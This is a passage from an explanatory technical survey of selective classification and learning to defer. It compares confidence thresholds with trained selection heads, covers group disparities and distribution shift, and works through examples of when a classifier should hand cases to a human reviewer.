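The finished network concentrates on the cases it keeps because of the weights gᵢ. An image with g close to 0 hardly affects the prediction head's loss, so training does little to improve its classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the numbers that the shared body computes for each image. In an ordinary network, the images formed fairly separate clusters by class, including those that a confidence threshold would reject. In SelectiveNet, the rejected aeroplanes, ships and birds overlapped. They interpret this to mean that the network uses less of its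 capacity to tell rejected images apart and may have more left for the others.

The table compares the selective risk of SelectiveNet with that of softmax response on an ordinary network of the same design. Selective risk is the percentage of wrong answers among the images a network answers. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers.

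| Data set | Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| SVHN | 80% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 95% | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 80% | 0.35 | 0.68 |

SelectiveNet did better than softmax response in almost every comparison, and it halved the error rate on images of cats and dogs at 80% coverage. The absolute gains are small. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, each method classifies 8,000 test images, and SelectiveNet gets about 69 wrong, compared with 84 for softmax response.

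The concentration also makes the network less flexible. When Geifman and El-Yaniv used a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage at 90%, its error rate was 2.65%, compared with 2.43% for one trained for 90%. The relative loss was larger at 70% coverage, where the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%. The best deferral curve therefore requires a separately trained network for each point, as with classifiers trained for a single rejection cost.

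The experiments also showed that a system can easily miss its intended coverage. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the softmax threshold on the training images so that the network would answer 75% of cases, it answered only 64% of the test images. SelectiveNet overshot and answered 80%. With the softmax threshold, a reviewer would therefore get 36 of every hundred cases instead of 25. Setting the threshold on fresh images solves the problem, and these images don't need labels because coverage depends only on the scores.

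### Does a trained selection head choose better than softmax?

SelectiveNet changes both how the network learns to classify and how it selects cases. To separate the two effects, one can keep the trained network, ignore its selection head, and rank cases by the prediction head's largest softmax output, a method called softmax response. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) cites experiments of this kind by Feng and colleagues (2023), in which purpose-built selection mechanisms did worse than softmax response on the same networks.

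*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports results for 18 methods. On one data set, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 11.4% at 90% coverage when it used its own selection head. The rate was 10.4% when the same network used softmax response instead, and 10.3% for an ordinary network with softmax response.

At 85% coverage the order reversed, with error rates of 8.1% for the selection head, 8.5% for softmax response on the same network and 9.2% for the ordinary network. Each figure has an uncertainty of more than a percentage point, so these data cannot show which of the three methods is best. Deep Gamblers did clearly worse, with 22.0% errors at 90% coverage. It adds an extra class meaning "abstain" and uses that class's probability to select cases. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) nevertheless describes Deep Gamblers' selective predictions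 as competitive.

There is a theoretical reason to expect softmax response to select well. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats selection as a statistical test that has to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best possible test ranks each case x by how much more typical it is of right answers than of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is

P(x | right) / P(x | wrong) = [ a(x) / (1 − a(x)) ] × [ P(wrong) / P(right) ]

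where a(x) is the classifier's probability of being right on x. The second factor is the same for every case, so the ratio rises and falls with a(x). If the largest softmax output equals a(x), ranking by softmax response is optimal and a selection head has nothing to add.

Real networks don't meet that condition exactly, so a second score could in principle improve on softmax. But a selection head has to learn from the network's mistakes, and a modern network makes few mistakes on its own training data, which is probably one reason for the disappointing results. A confidence rule based on softmax response is therefore a strong baseline, and later methods need to outperform it on the same network.

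The quality of the ranking still depends on how developers train the network. Label smoothing, a common technique that makes classifiers more accurate, trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1 and spread the remainder over the other classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found across many large tasks and network designs that smoothing consistently makes confidence a worse guide to which answers to accept. They traced the effect to the training signal, where smoothing pushes down the highest raw score more when the answer is probably right than when it is probably wrong. This brings the confidences of right and wrong answers closer together. A developer who picks the most accurate network may therefore pick one whose confidence is less useful for deferral.

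### Errors made with high confidence

Some errors lie above the threshold however good the ranking is. In the ImageNet experiment with the 2% guarantee, ResNet-50 answered about 14,800 of the 25,000 test photographs. About 280 of those answers were wrong even by the top-5 standard, and no reviewer would have seen them. With a 1% guarantee, about 80 such errors remained, but the network answered about 5,300 fewer photographs, which meant about 27 extra reviews for each error removed.

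Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a selective model can be more accurate on average and still let through wrong predictions with high confidence. The reviewer's skill makes no difference in these cases, because even a radiologist who would spot every missed tumour cannot do so if the system never shows her the images. Since no human decisions exist for the cases the classifier kept, someone has to check a random sample of them to find such errors.

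If confident errors were spread evenly over all kinds of cases, the guaranteed error rate would describe the risk well. Often they cluster.

### Groups for which abstaining makes accuracy worse

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients are the most important to find, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

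Jones and colleagues used five data sets with known shortcuts. In CelebA's photographs of celebrities, hair colour correlates with gender. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with a water or land background. In the X-ray data set, the shortcut is the presence of support devices such as tubes. In the online comments of CivilComments, toxicity correlates with mentions of Christianity, and in MultiNLI's sentence pairs, negation words correlate with the logical relation between the sentences. The researchers split each data set into groups by correct label and shortcut, trained standard networks, and tracked each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

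As the network abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five data sets. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell, so the network's most confident answers about that group were the ones most likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, the X-rays and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI it rose, but slowly. When the network answered half of the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to softmax.

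Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the network's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is half the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to its answer, so it is 0 when a two-class network is undecided. The network abstains when its confidence is below a threshold τ, which removes the cases with margins between −τ and τ. This leaves confident right answers in the right-hand tail of the distribution and confident errors in the left-hand tail. For a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, they prove that raising the threshold always improves accuracy if the classifier is right on at least half of all cases, and always worsens it otherwise.

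As an invented example, suppose the margins in group A are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and those in group B with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation. Without abstaining, the classifier is right on 93% of group A and 31% of group B. With τ = 1, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises to 99% in group A but falls to 18% in group B. The overall figures can still look excellent if group B is small.

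When a reviewer handles the deferred cases, the system's accuracy depends on the reviewer's answers as well as the classifier's. In the example, the threshold sends 62% of group B to the reviewer, compared with 30% of group A. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time in both groups, joint accuracy rises from 31% to 63% in group B and from 93% to 96% in group A. The gap narrows even though the classifier has become less accurate on the group B cases it answers. But 31% of group B still receives a confident wrong answer that nobody checks, compared with less than 1% of group A. Jones and colleagues measured only the answered cases and left the cost and fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

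They also tested a remedy called group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the group that is currently doing worst, whereas standard training minimises the average loss. Networks trained this way were about equally accurate on all groups when they did not abstain, and abstaining then consistently improved worst-group accuracy. The method needs group labels for the training data, which developers often don't have; an X-ray archive, for example, may not record which patients had a chest tube.

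Rare classes can suffer in a similar way. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) examines conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels. The method uses held-out data to set a cut-off so that the set contains the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. In the paper's system, the classifier decides cases whose set has exactly one label, and a human reviews the rest.

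With one cut-off for all cases, the method can include the true label in 90% of cases overall while doing so for 96% of the common class and less than 1% of the rare class. Singh and colleagues used credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so missing nearly all the fraud would hardly affect the overall rate. The set for a fraudulent payment may then contain only "legitimate", and no human looks at the payment. In their 3,150 runs on 15 data sets from finance, medicine, industry and other fields, using a separate cut-off for each class raised the rate for the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Like the class-specific thresholds for crops, separate cut-offs help when errors are concentrated in particular classes, but they cannot correct for errors in a group that has no label of its own, such as patients without chest tubes.

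### When the new data differ from the training data

Thresholds and guarantees both depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Doku distinguishes two reasons why a prediction can be uncertain. The system may have too few observations, as with a new customer, or it may have plenty of observations of a situation that has since changed. In tests on film ratings, online shopping and hospital data, abstaining worked almost as it should when the uncertainty came mainly from having too few observations.

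The second kind caused trouble when Doku split the film ratings by date, so that the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. Raising the threshold then made accuracy drop as often as abstaining at random did. Many old ratings are little help in predicting the ratings of someone whose taste has changed. Two other signals, disagreement among several models and the age of the data, each reduced the number of drops from three to one or two.

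One weakness of softmax-based confidence scores, as *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out, is that they are sensitive to the scale of the network's raw scores. For example, a network might score two images on five classes. The first image gets raw scores of 1 and 0 for the two leading classes and very low scores for the rest. The second gets a raw score of 2 for one class and 0 for each of the other four. Their softmax confidences are 0.73 and 0.65, but doubling all the raw scores changes these to 0.88 and 0.93, which reverses the order. A score based on the gap between the two highest raw scores ranks the second image higher in both cases.

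In a case study from *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a complete deferral system at the site it was trained on and in new places. They used weather and river-flow data to predict on which days the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They trained the classifier on data from before 2011, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days from 2015 onwards. Their main scenario uses illustrative costs of 1 for an expert review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day.

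One study compared Chow's rule, which defers when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, with a second model that predicts the classifier's errors from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement among the classifier's components and distance from the training data. The second model is not learned deferral, because it used no information about the reviewer's past decisions. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction received a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one was 0.889, compared with 0.869 for confidence. Chow's rule still had a lower cost. With a perfect reviewer, its cost was 0.416 per day and it sent 31% of days to review, compared with 0.567 and 44% for the second model.

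The costs explain how a better ranking can lead to worse decisions. When the classifier predicts a safe day, an error costs 100 times as much as a review, so the system should ask for a review whenever the risk of error is above 1%. The second model had to learn to estimate such small risks from 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on only about 98 of them. That is too few errors to reliably distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

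When Yu and colleagues tested a deliberately overconfident classifier, deferring on confidence alone (Chow's rule) cost 1.478 per day, more than reviewing every day, while the second model cost 0.566. On 12 ordinary classifiers, however, the second model beat Chow's rule only six times. A simpler correction, which adjusted the confidence separately for "warm" and "safe" predictions, also beat Chow's rule six times, and the two corrections had no detectable difference in average cost. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the confidence scores, and little from the extra signals.

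After testing the classifier on the river it was trained on, Yu and colleagues applied it without adjustment to ten other river stations. The classifier was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. The confidence scores gave far too little warning that the classifier no longer worked. The second model had a safeguard that assumed a risk of at least 50% for any day too far from the training data. The safeguard flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything to the reviewer at a cost of 1 per day. With a perfect reviewer, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations.

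The safeguard detected that the data were unfamiliar, but it could not identify which days most needed a reviewer. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days to be reviewed at 10%, 30% or 50%, the second model and Chow's rule did about equally well, and neither was reliably better than the alternatives. Similarly, a hospital that installs a classifier from elsewhere could notice that its images look different and review every case for a while, but it would need its own labelled cases before it could trust a threshold again.

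Deferring cases improves accuracy only when the reviewer gets more of them right than the classifier does. On the home river, missed warm days carried such a heavy penalty that the second model sent many fairly safe predictions to review, and the classifier was right on 93% of the deferred days. With a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%. With one who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, equally often on easy and difficult days, which real reviewers may not do.

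## For which patterns of human error is confidence alone enough?

If a reviewer is equally likely to be wrong on every case, like the simulated ones in the river study, and the model's confidence scores are accurate, no rule can choose which cases to defer better than a confidence threshold. For other reviewers, whether a threshold is good enough depends on which cases they find hard.

### The optimal rule

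In the joint error, a case x costs 1 − a(x) if the classifier decides it and 1 − h(x) + c if the reviewer does, so deferring is cheaper when

h(x) − a(x) > c.

The left side is the accuracy gained by a review, and the right side is the gain needed to justify one. The network's accuracy is 0.80 on both of the earlier mammograms, while the radiologist's is 0.95 on the first and 0.70 on the second. A review therefore changes accuracy by 0.15 on the first and −0.10 on the second, so with c = 0.02 only the first should go to the radiologist.

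The derivation takes a(x) as given, so it holds for any classifier. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove the rule for cascades, and Mozannar and Sontag had already proved it for human experts whose reviews are free.

A hospital may have a fixed number of reading hours instead of a fixed penalty for each review. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove that the best rule then still puts a threshold on the difference between the model's expected loss and the human's. The hospital sorts cases by the gain from deferring, h(x) − a(x), and defers those with the largest gains first, until the hours run out or no remaining case has a positive gain. If the radiologist can read 200 images and the 200th largest gain is 0.12, the hospital should behave as if each review carried a penalty of about 0.12.

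### Constant reviewer accuracy gives Chow's rule

Suppose the reviewer has the same accuracy h₀ on every case. The optimal rule becomes "defer when a(x) is below h₀ − c". This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of

d = 1 − h₀ + c,

which is the reviewer's error rate plus the cost of the review. With h₀ = 0.95 and c = 0.02, d is 0.07 and the system defers every case with a confidence below 0.93. With a weaker reviewer, at h₀ = 0.85, the threshold drops to 0.83. The order in which the system defers cases stays the same, so a hospital that replaces one evenly accurate reviewer with another only has to move the threshold.

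*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves a similar result for training. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, a system trained to defer and a system trained to reject minimise the same objective, once the penalty per deferral is adjusted by that constant loss. Because a deferral rule depends only on the input x, it is enough that the reviewer's chance of being right is the same for every x. The loss on individual cases can still vary, as it must for any reviewer who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

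"Chow's rule" can refer to two different rules. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the general rule, in which the expert's expected loss varies from case to case. In the older, narrower sense, every rejection incurs the same loss.

### What a wrong decision costs

Jitkrittum and colleagues also calculate how much a rule loses compared with the optimal one. Each wrongly assigned case, whether deferred or kept, costs the distance between its gain and the price of a review:

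extra cost = average over all cases of |h(x) − a(x) − c| × (1 if the rule assigns x wrongly, 0 if not)

For the two mammograms, leaving the first to the model by mistake adds 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13 to the loss, and deferring the second by mistake adds 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A confidence rule treats them alike, so it always makes one of these mistakes.

A wrong deferral decision adds little to the expected loss when the reviewer's advantage is close to the penalty for a review. If the advantage is 0.03 and the penalty is 0.02, keeping the case adds only 0.01. A confidence rule can therefore disagree with the optimal rule on many cases and still perform almost as well, as long as those cases are near this break-even point.

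### When the two orderings agree

A confidence rule defers cases in order of a(x), starting with the lowest. The optimal rule defers them in order of a(x) − h(x), again starting with the lowest. Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues compares the two orders. Suppose that for any two cases x and x′,

a(x) ≤ a(x′) exactly when a(x) − h(x) ≤ a(x′) − h(x′).

If the confidence rule and the optimal rule rank cases in the same order, they have the same deferral curve. At a deferral rate of 30%, for example, each rule defers the first 30% of cases, so both defer the same cases.

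In their comment on the lemma, Jitkrittum and colleagues say that confidence is optimal "if and only if" the two orders agree, but they prove only that agreement is sufficient. It is not strictly necessary, because cases can tie. Suppose a reviewer is exactly ten percentage points more accurate than the classifier on every case. Then a(x) − h(x) is −0.10 everywhere, while a(x) varies, so the condition fails. But every review gains the same ten points, so deferring in order of confidence is as good as any other order.

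The lemma applies to the true a(x), which a softmax output only estimates. If those estimates are misleading on new data, as at the unfamiliar river stations, a confidence rule can fail even with a reviewer who is equally accurate on every case.

For a system that will run at only one setting, a much weaker condition than the lemma's is enough. At a given review cost c, some confidence threshold must separate the cases worth deferring from the rest, which means that the gain h(x) − a(x) crosses c once, from above to below, as confidence rises. The table shows an invented reviewer for whom this holds even though the orders differ.

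| Cases | Model accuracy | Reviewer accuracy | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| very hard | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| easy | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

A confidence rule can be optimal at one deferral rate but not at a lower one. At c = 0.02, the system should defer both the hard and the very hard cases, and any confidence threshold between 0.65 and 0.98 does that. But if the reviewer has time for only some of them, the rule defers the very hard cases, where a review gains 20 points, before the hard ones, where a review gains 30.

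### How steeply the reviewer's accuracy falls

The best-known reason for human error is that some cases are hard for everyone. Both the classifier and the reviewer are less accurate on a blurred image or an ironic post. Shared difficulty doesn't harm the confidence rule if the reviewer's accuracy falls more slowly than the classifier's. Here are three more invented reviewers, with the gain from a review in brackets.

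| Reviewer | Model accuracy 0.95 | Model accuracy 0.80 | Model accuracy 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.92 (−0.03) | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.92 (0.32) |
| falls slowly | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.85 (0.25) |
| falls steeply | 0.99 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.62 (0.02) |

For the first two reviewers, the gain from deferring grows as the model's accuracy falls, so it is optimal to defer the least confident cases first. This is true even though the second reviewer's error rate rises from 3% on the easiest cases to 15% on the hardest. The reviewer's accuracy falls by 12 points between the two, while the model's falls by 35.

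The third reviewer's accuracy falls by 37 points, slightly more than the model's. At c = 0.03, the best rule would defer the cases at 0.95 and 0.80 and keep those at 0.60, which no single threshold can do. A rule with two limits could do this by deferring only cases of middling and high confidence. It would still use only the model's confidence, but its designer would need to know how the reviewer's accuracy changes with that confidence.

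Some evidence suggests that shared difficulty is common. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of people and language models and finds them positively correlated, quite strongly on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, and more modestly on TESS, a group of social-science studies. The researchers also tried prompts that asked the model to correct for human errors, to reason against the human's view, or to rely on different information. The correlation stayed positive in every case except contrarian reasoning on TESS. These are errors in numerical forecasts, and a classifier's mistakes may behave differently. A positive correlation also doesn't show whether the human's errors rise faster or slower than the model's, which determines whether a confidence threshold puts the cases in the right order.

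### Erratic reviewers

A reviewer may be wrong on one image in ten because of tiredness, interruptions or slips of the hand. If these errors are equally likely on every image, the reviewer's chance of being right, h(x), is 0.90 everywhere and the confidence rule is optimal. Records of the reviewer's past decisions would not help choose which cases to defer, because no feature of the image predicts the errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that if a model cannot predict the second decision-maker's performance from x, the best it can do is predict the average for every case, which makes the trained rule equivalent to a confidence rule.

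Erratic errors matter when their frequency depends on the case. For example, radiologists may disagree with one another, and with their own earlier readings, more often on dense breast tissue than on fatty tissue. The image shows the density, so h(x) is lower for dense images.

Okati and colleagues show why a deferral rule has to account for this disagreement and cannot replace the reviewers with their average answer. Suppose an image shows cancer, and 60% of radiologists would call it suspicious. The majority is right, but a randomly assigned radiologist has a 40% chance of missing the cancer. Under squared loss, which their proof uses, the average answer of 0.6 has a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a single radiologist has an expected loss of 0.40. The difference of 0.24 is the variance of the radiologists' answers, and a rule that omits it defers too many of the images on which they disagree.

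### Specialist reviewers

The confidence rule falls short when the reviewer's accuracy differs between cases on which the classifier has the same confidence. Madras and colleagues give the example of a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer that usually contains dark pigment. The classifier learns to hand over the rare melanomas without pigment, on which it is inaccurate. But if the doctor is even less accurate on these, patients would be better off with the classifier's uncertain answer. For other illnesses, the doctor may be so accurate that the classifier should hand over even cases on which its confidence is fairly high.

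Jitkrittum and colleagues describe an extreme case with L classes, where the second decision-maker is almost always right on one part of the data and guesses at random on the rest, with an accuracy of 1/L. If the classifier does poorly on both parts, a confidence rule defers both. With ten classes, a classifier that is right on 40% of the second part has low confidence there, but a guess is right only 10% of the time. Deferring those cases lowers accuracy on them by 30 points and requires a review of each one.

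Uneven accuracy alone does not make a reviewer a specialist in this sense. A confidence threshold suits a radiologist who is excellent on unclear images and careless with obvious ones, because her advantage over the classifier is largest where the classifier is least sure. Problems arise when a reviewer's accuracy varies in ways that the classifier's confidence does not reflect.

*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) points out that experts may also be biased against certain groups. Madras and colleagues consider a judge who uses a risk score in bail decisions. If the score is uncertain for one group of defendants and the judge is very inaccurate or biased towards that group, a confidence rule passes these defendants to the judge. If the group is small, the loss in overall accuracy can be small even though it falls entirely on the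 group's members.

### Cases that neither can decide

A reviewer may also be no better than the classifier on the cases that are hardest for the classifier. For example, an image may be too blurred for anyone to read, or a post may be ambiguous without the surrounding conversation. The confidence rule defers these cases first, but if a(x) and h(x) are both 0.5, a review doesn't improve expected accuracy and still costs c.

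Suppose 100 posts are ambiguous in this way, and on another 100 the classifier is right 70% of the time and the moderator 95%. If the moderator has time for 100 reviews, a confidence rule sends them only the ambiguous posts, and accuracy doesn't change. Reviewing the other 100 instead would result in 25 more correct decisions. If the moderator has time for 200 reviews, the confidence rule sends them both groups and achieves the same gain, but half of the reviews don't improve accuracy.

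Jitkrittum and colleagues discuss this pattern as label noise, where some of the recorded answers are random. The classifier and the reviewer then both seem to perform at chance because there is no reliable answer to match. It matters whether the cases themselves are undecidable or only the records are wrong. If a clerk entered random diagnoses for readable images, the radiologist may still be right on most of them, but a system that estimated h(x) from those records would wrongly withhold the images from her.

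Dividing cases by who gets them right shows what confidence leaves out. Given x, there are four possibilities: both are right, only the reviewer is right, only the classifier is right, or both are wrong. In these terms,

h(x) − a(x) = P(only the reviewer is right) − P(only the classifier is right)

1 − a(x) = P(only the reviewer is right) + P(both are wrong).

The first line is the gain from a review, and the confidence rule ranks cases by the second. The rule gives the same priority to a case the reviewer would correct and a case nobody can solve.

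*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted questions from several benchmarks into these four groups. On most of the benchmarks, including the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, the AI alone was right substantially more often than the human alone. Humans could correct the AI in relatively few cases, so the benefit of human review depended on finding those cases. In Raghu and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. When so few cases are worth reviewing, a system that also sends reviewers unsolvable cases can easily waste most of their time. Selecting cases by low confidence may still work well enough if few of the other uncertain cases are unsolvable.

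### Information only the reviewer sees

The reviewer knows things that are missing from the model's input x, such as the patient's history. In Mozannar and Sontag's optimal deferral rule, this information affects the decision only through the probability that the reviewer is right given x.

Suppose earlier mammograms exist for half of the patients, and the radiologist is right 99% of the time when she has them and 85% of the time when she doesn't. If x contains only the new image, and the image doesn't reveal whether older ones exist, h(x) is 0.92 for everyone. Now suppose a second radiologist never has earlier mammograms and makes random mistakes on 8% of images. Her h(x) is also 0.92, so the optimal rule treats both radiologists the same way.

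The best rule can change if the hospital adds a field to x that records whether earlier images exist. Say the classifier is right on 88% of these mammograms with or without the field, and c is 0.02. Without the field, the best rule defers every patient and reaches 92% accuracy. With the field, it defers only the half with earlier images, where the radiologist is right on 99%. The classifier is right on 88% of the rest, so overall accuracy rises to 93.5% with half as many reviews. The radiologist is no more accurate than before, but she now counts as a specialist because x shows where she has the advantage, so whether a reviewer is a specialist depends partly on what the system records about each case.

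Extra information is also the only way to improve on an ideal classifier, one that always picks the most probable class given x. If the reviewer sees only x, their accuracy h(x) is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often they give each answer. This average can't exceed the largest class probability, which is the classifier's accuracy a(x), so no case is worth deferring. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so reviewers can sometimes help even without extra information.

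Keswani and colleagues conclude that the system usually cannot imitate the expert's answers, because it doesn't see the extra information, but it can still learn for which inputs x the expert is likely to be more accurate than the classifier. A deferral rule needs only this, since the expert supplies the answer. Soen and colleagues similarly say that a system should defer when the ambiguity favours the expert, rather than whenever the answer is ambiguous.

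### How much a confidence rule can lose

The patterns differ in how much the reviewer's accuracy varies among cases with the same model confidence. This variation limits how much modelling the reviewer can help. The following bound is derived here, not taken from the papers. It assumes a fixed classifier whose confidence equals a(x).

Let m(a) be the reviewer's average accuracy on all cases with confidence a. Given only the confidence, the expected net gain from deferring such a case is m(a) − a − c. The best rule that uses only confidence defers when this gain is positive. Its improvement over never deferring is the average of (m(a) − a − c)₊, where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The best rule that also uses h(x) improves on never deferring by the average of (h(x) − a(x) − c)₊.

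To compare the two, split the net gain from a review into a part that confidence shows and a part that it doesn't:

u = m(a) − a − c  and  v = h(x) − m(a), so that u + v = h(x) − a(x) − c.

For any two numbers, (u + v)₊ ≤ u₊ + v₊. Averaged over all cases, this means that knowing h(x) adds at most the average of v₊. At every level of confidence, v averages to zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same total size, and the average of v₊ is half the average of |v|. Therefore

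benefit of modelling the reviewer ≤ ½ × average of |h(x) − m(a(x))|.

The right side is half the mean absolute deviation of the reviewer's accuracy from its average at the same confidence. If the reviewer's accuracy typically differs from that average by 4 points, knowing h(x) exactly can reduce the joint error by at most 2 points.

The same limit holds when the number of reviews is fixed. Suppose the best possible rule defers a certain share of cases at each level of confidence. A second rule that defers the same shares, but picks the cases at random within each level, needs equally many reviews and uses only the confidence. Compared with the best rule, it loses the average of v on the cases that the best rule defers, which can't be more than the average of v₊.

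The bound often overstates the benefit of knowing h(x), which helps only when it changes a decision. If deferring at some confidence level has an average net gain of 20 points, and the reviewer's accuracy varies by 5 points around its average, then deferring is right for every case at that level and knowing h(x) adds nothing. The bound is exact when the average net gain is zero. Deferring every case at that level then gives the same expected accuracy as deferring none, while a rule that uses h(x) can defer only the cases where the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

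The limit is also tighter when the reviewer and classifier struggle with the same cases, because the classifier's confidence then already predicts much of the reviewer's performance. If σ is the standard deviation of h(x) over all cases and ρ is the correlation between h(x) and a(x), the benefit is at most ½ × σ × √(1 − ρ²). For σ = 0.10, this limit is 5 points at ρ = 0 and 3 points at ρ = 0.8.

The bound applies to the best rule based on confidence alone, which may need more than one threshold, as it does for the reviewer whose accuracy falls steeply. A rule with a single threshold can lose more than the bound. If m(a) − a crosses the review cost only once, from above to below as confidence rises, the best rule is to defer below a single threshold, and the bound applies to that rule.

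Both assumptions matter too. A developer who can retrain the classifier may gain more by letting it concentrate on the cases the reviewer finds hard. If the confidence scores are wrong, a trained deferral rule may do better because it corrects them. Some of the rules in the river study did this with no knowledge of the reviewer. But the bound assumes perfect knowledge of h(x). A rule that has to estimate h(x) from a limited number of past decisions will gain less, and may even do worse than the confidence rule.

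### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a platform has to classify 1,000 posts. On 600 easy ones, the classifier is right 98% of the time and the moderator 95%. The other 400 are harder, and the classifier is right on 65% of them. Half of these hard posts are type B, say posts in a regional dialect, and half are type C, say posts full of gaming slang. The classifier is equally confident on both types. On its own, it gets 588 easy posts and 260 hard ones right, an accuracy of 84.8%.

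A generalist moderator is right on 90% of both B and C. A specialist who grew up with the dialect but doesn't know the slang is right on 95% of B and 50% of C. Reviews are free for now, and the accuracies are expected values.

| Moderator | Deferred cases | Reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 84.8% |
| generalist | all of B and C | 400 | 94.8% |
| specialist | all of B and C | 400 | 87.8% |
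| specialist | B only | 200 | 90.8% |
| specialist | half of B and C, at random | 200 | 86.3% |

The confidence rule is optimal for the generalist. It defers the 400 posts the classifier is unsure about, and each review gains 25 points. A model of this moderator could not improve the choice of which posts to defer, because her accuracy is the same for all posts at a given confidence level.

With the specialist, the confidence rule still improves on the classifier alone, but it reaches only 87.8%. Deferring just the B posts gives 90.8% with half the reviews. The regret formula explains this 3-point difference, since the confidence rule wrongly defers 200 of the 1,000 posts and loses 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 on each.

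The specialist's average accuracy on the uncertain posts is 72.5%, and her accuracy on each type differs from that by 22.5 points. Uncertain posts make up 40% of all posts, so the mean absolute deviation is 9 points and the bound on the loss is 4.5 points. The actual loss is smaller because her review of an uncertain post raises accuracy by 7.5 points on average, so deferring all of these posts is still reasonable.

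If the moderator has time for only 200 reviews, the loss reaches the full 4.5 points. The confidence rule can't distinguish B from C, so it picks 200 of the 400 uncertain posts at random and reaches 86.3%, compared with 90.8% for deferring B. With the same 200 reviews, the generalist would reach 89.8%. The specialist would therefore be 1 point better than the generalist if the platform knows where she is strong, but 3.5 points worse if it relies on confidence.

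The result is very different for a milder specialist, who is right on 95% of B and 85% of C. With 400 free reviews, modeling her accuracy adds nothing, because she is better than the classifier on both types and the system should defer every B and C case. With 200 reviews, it adds one point, again the most the bound allows.

The loss also depends on c, the price of a review. For the original specialist, the confidence rule loses 3 points when reviews are free. This grows with the price because the rule also pays for 200 useless reviews. The loss peaks at 4.5 points when c is 0.075, where the average uncertain post is barely worth a review. Above that price, the confidence rule stops deferring and misses the B posts instead. The loss then shrinks until c reaches 0.30, where even the B posts are no longer worth a review.

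## How does learned deferral use what is known about the reviewer?

In the example with 1,000 posts, the platform knew that its specialist moderator was right on 95% of the dialect posts and 50% of the slang posts. A real platform has to estimate where she makes mistakes, using only a record of her past decisions. One design estimates the classifier's and the reviewer's accuracy separately and compares them. Another trains a single model to predict the difference between the two accuracies. A third trains the classifier and the deferral rule together and treats "defer" as one more possible answer.

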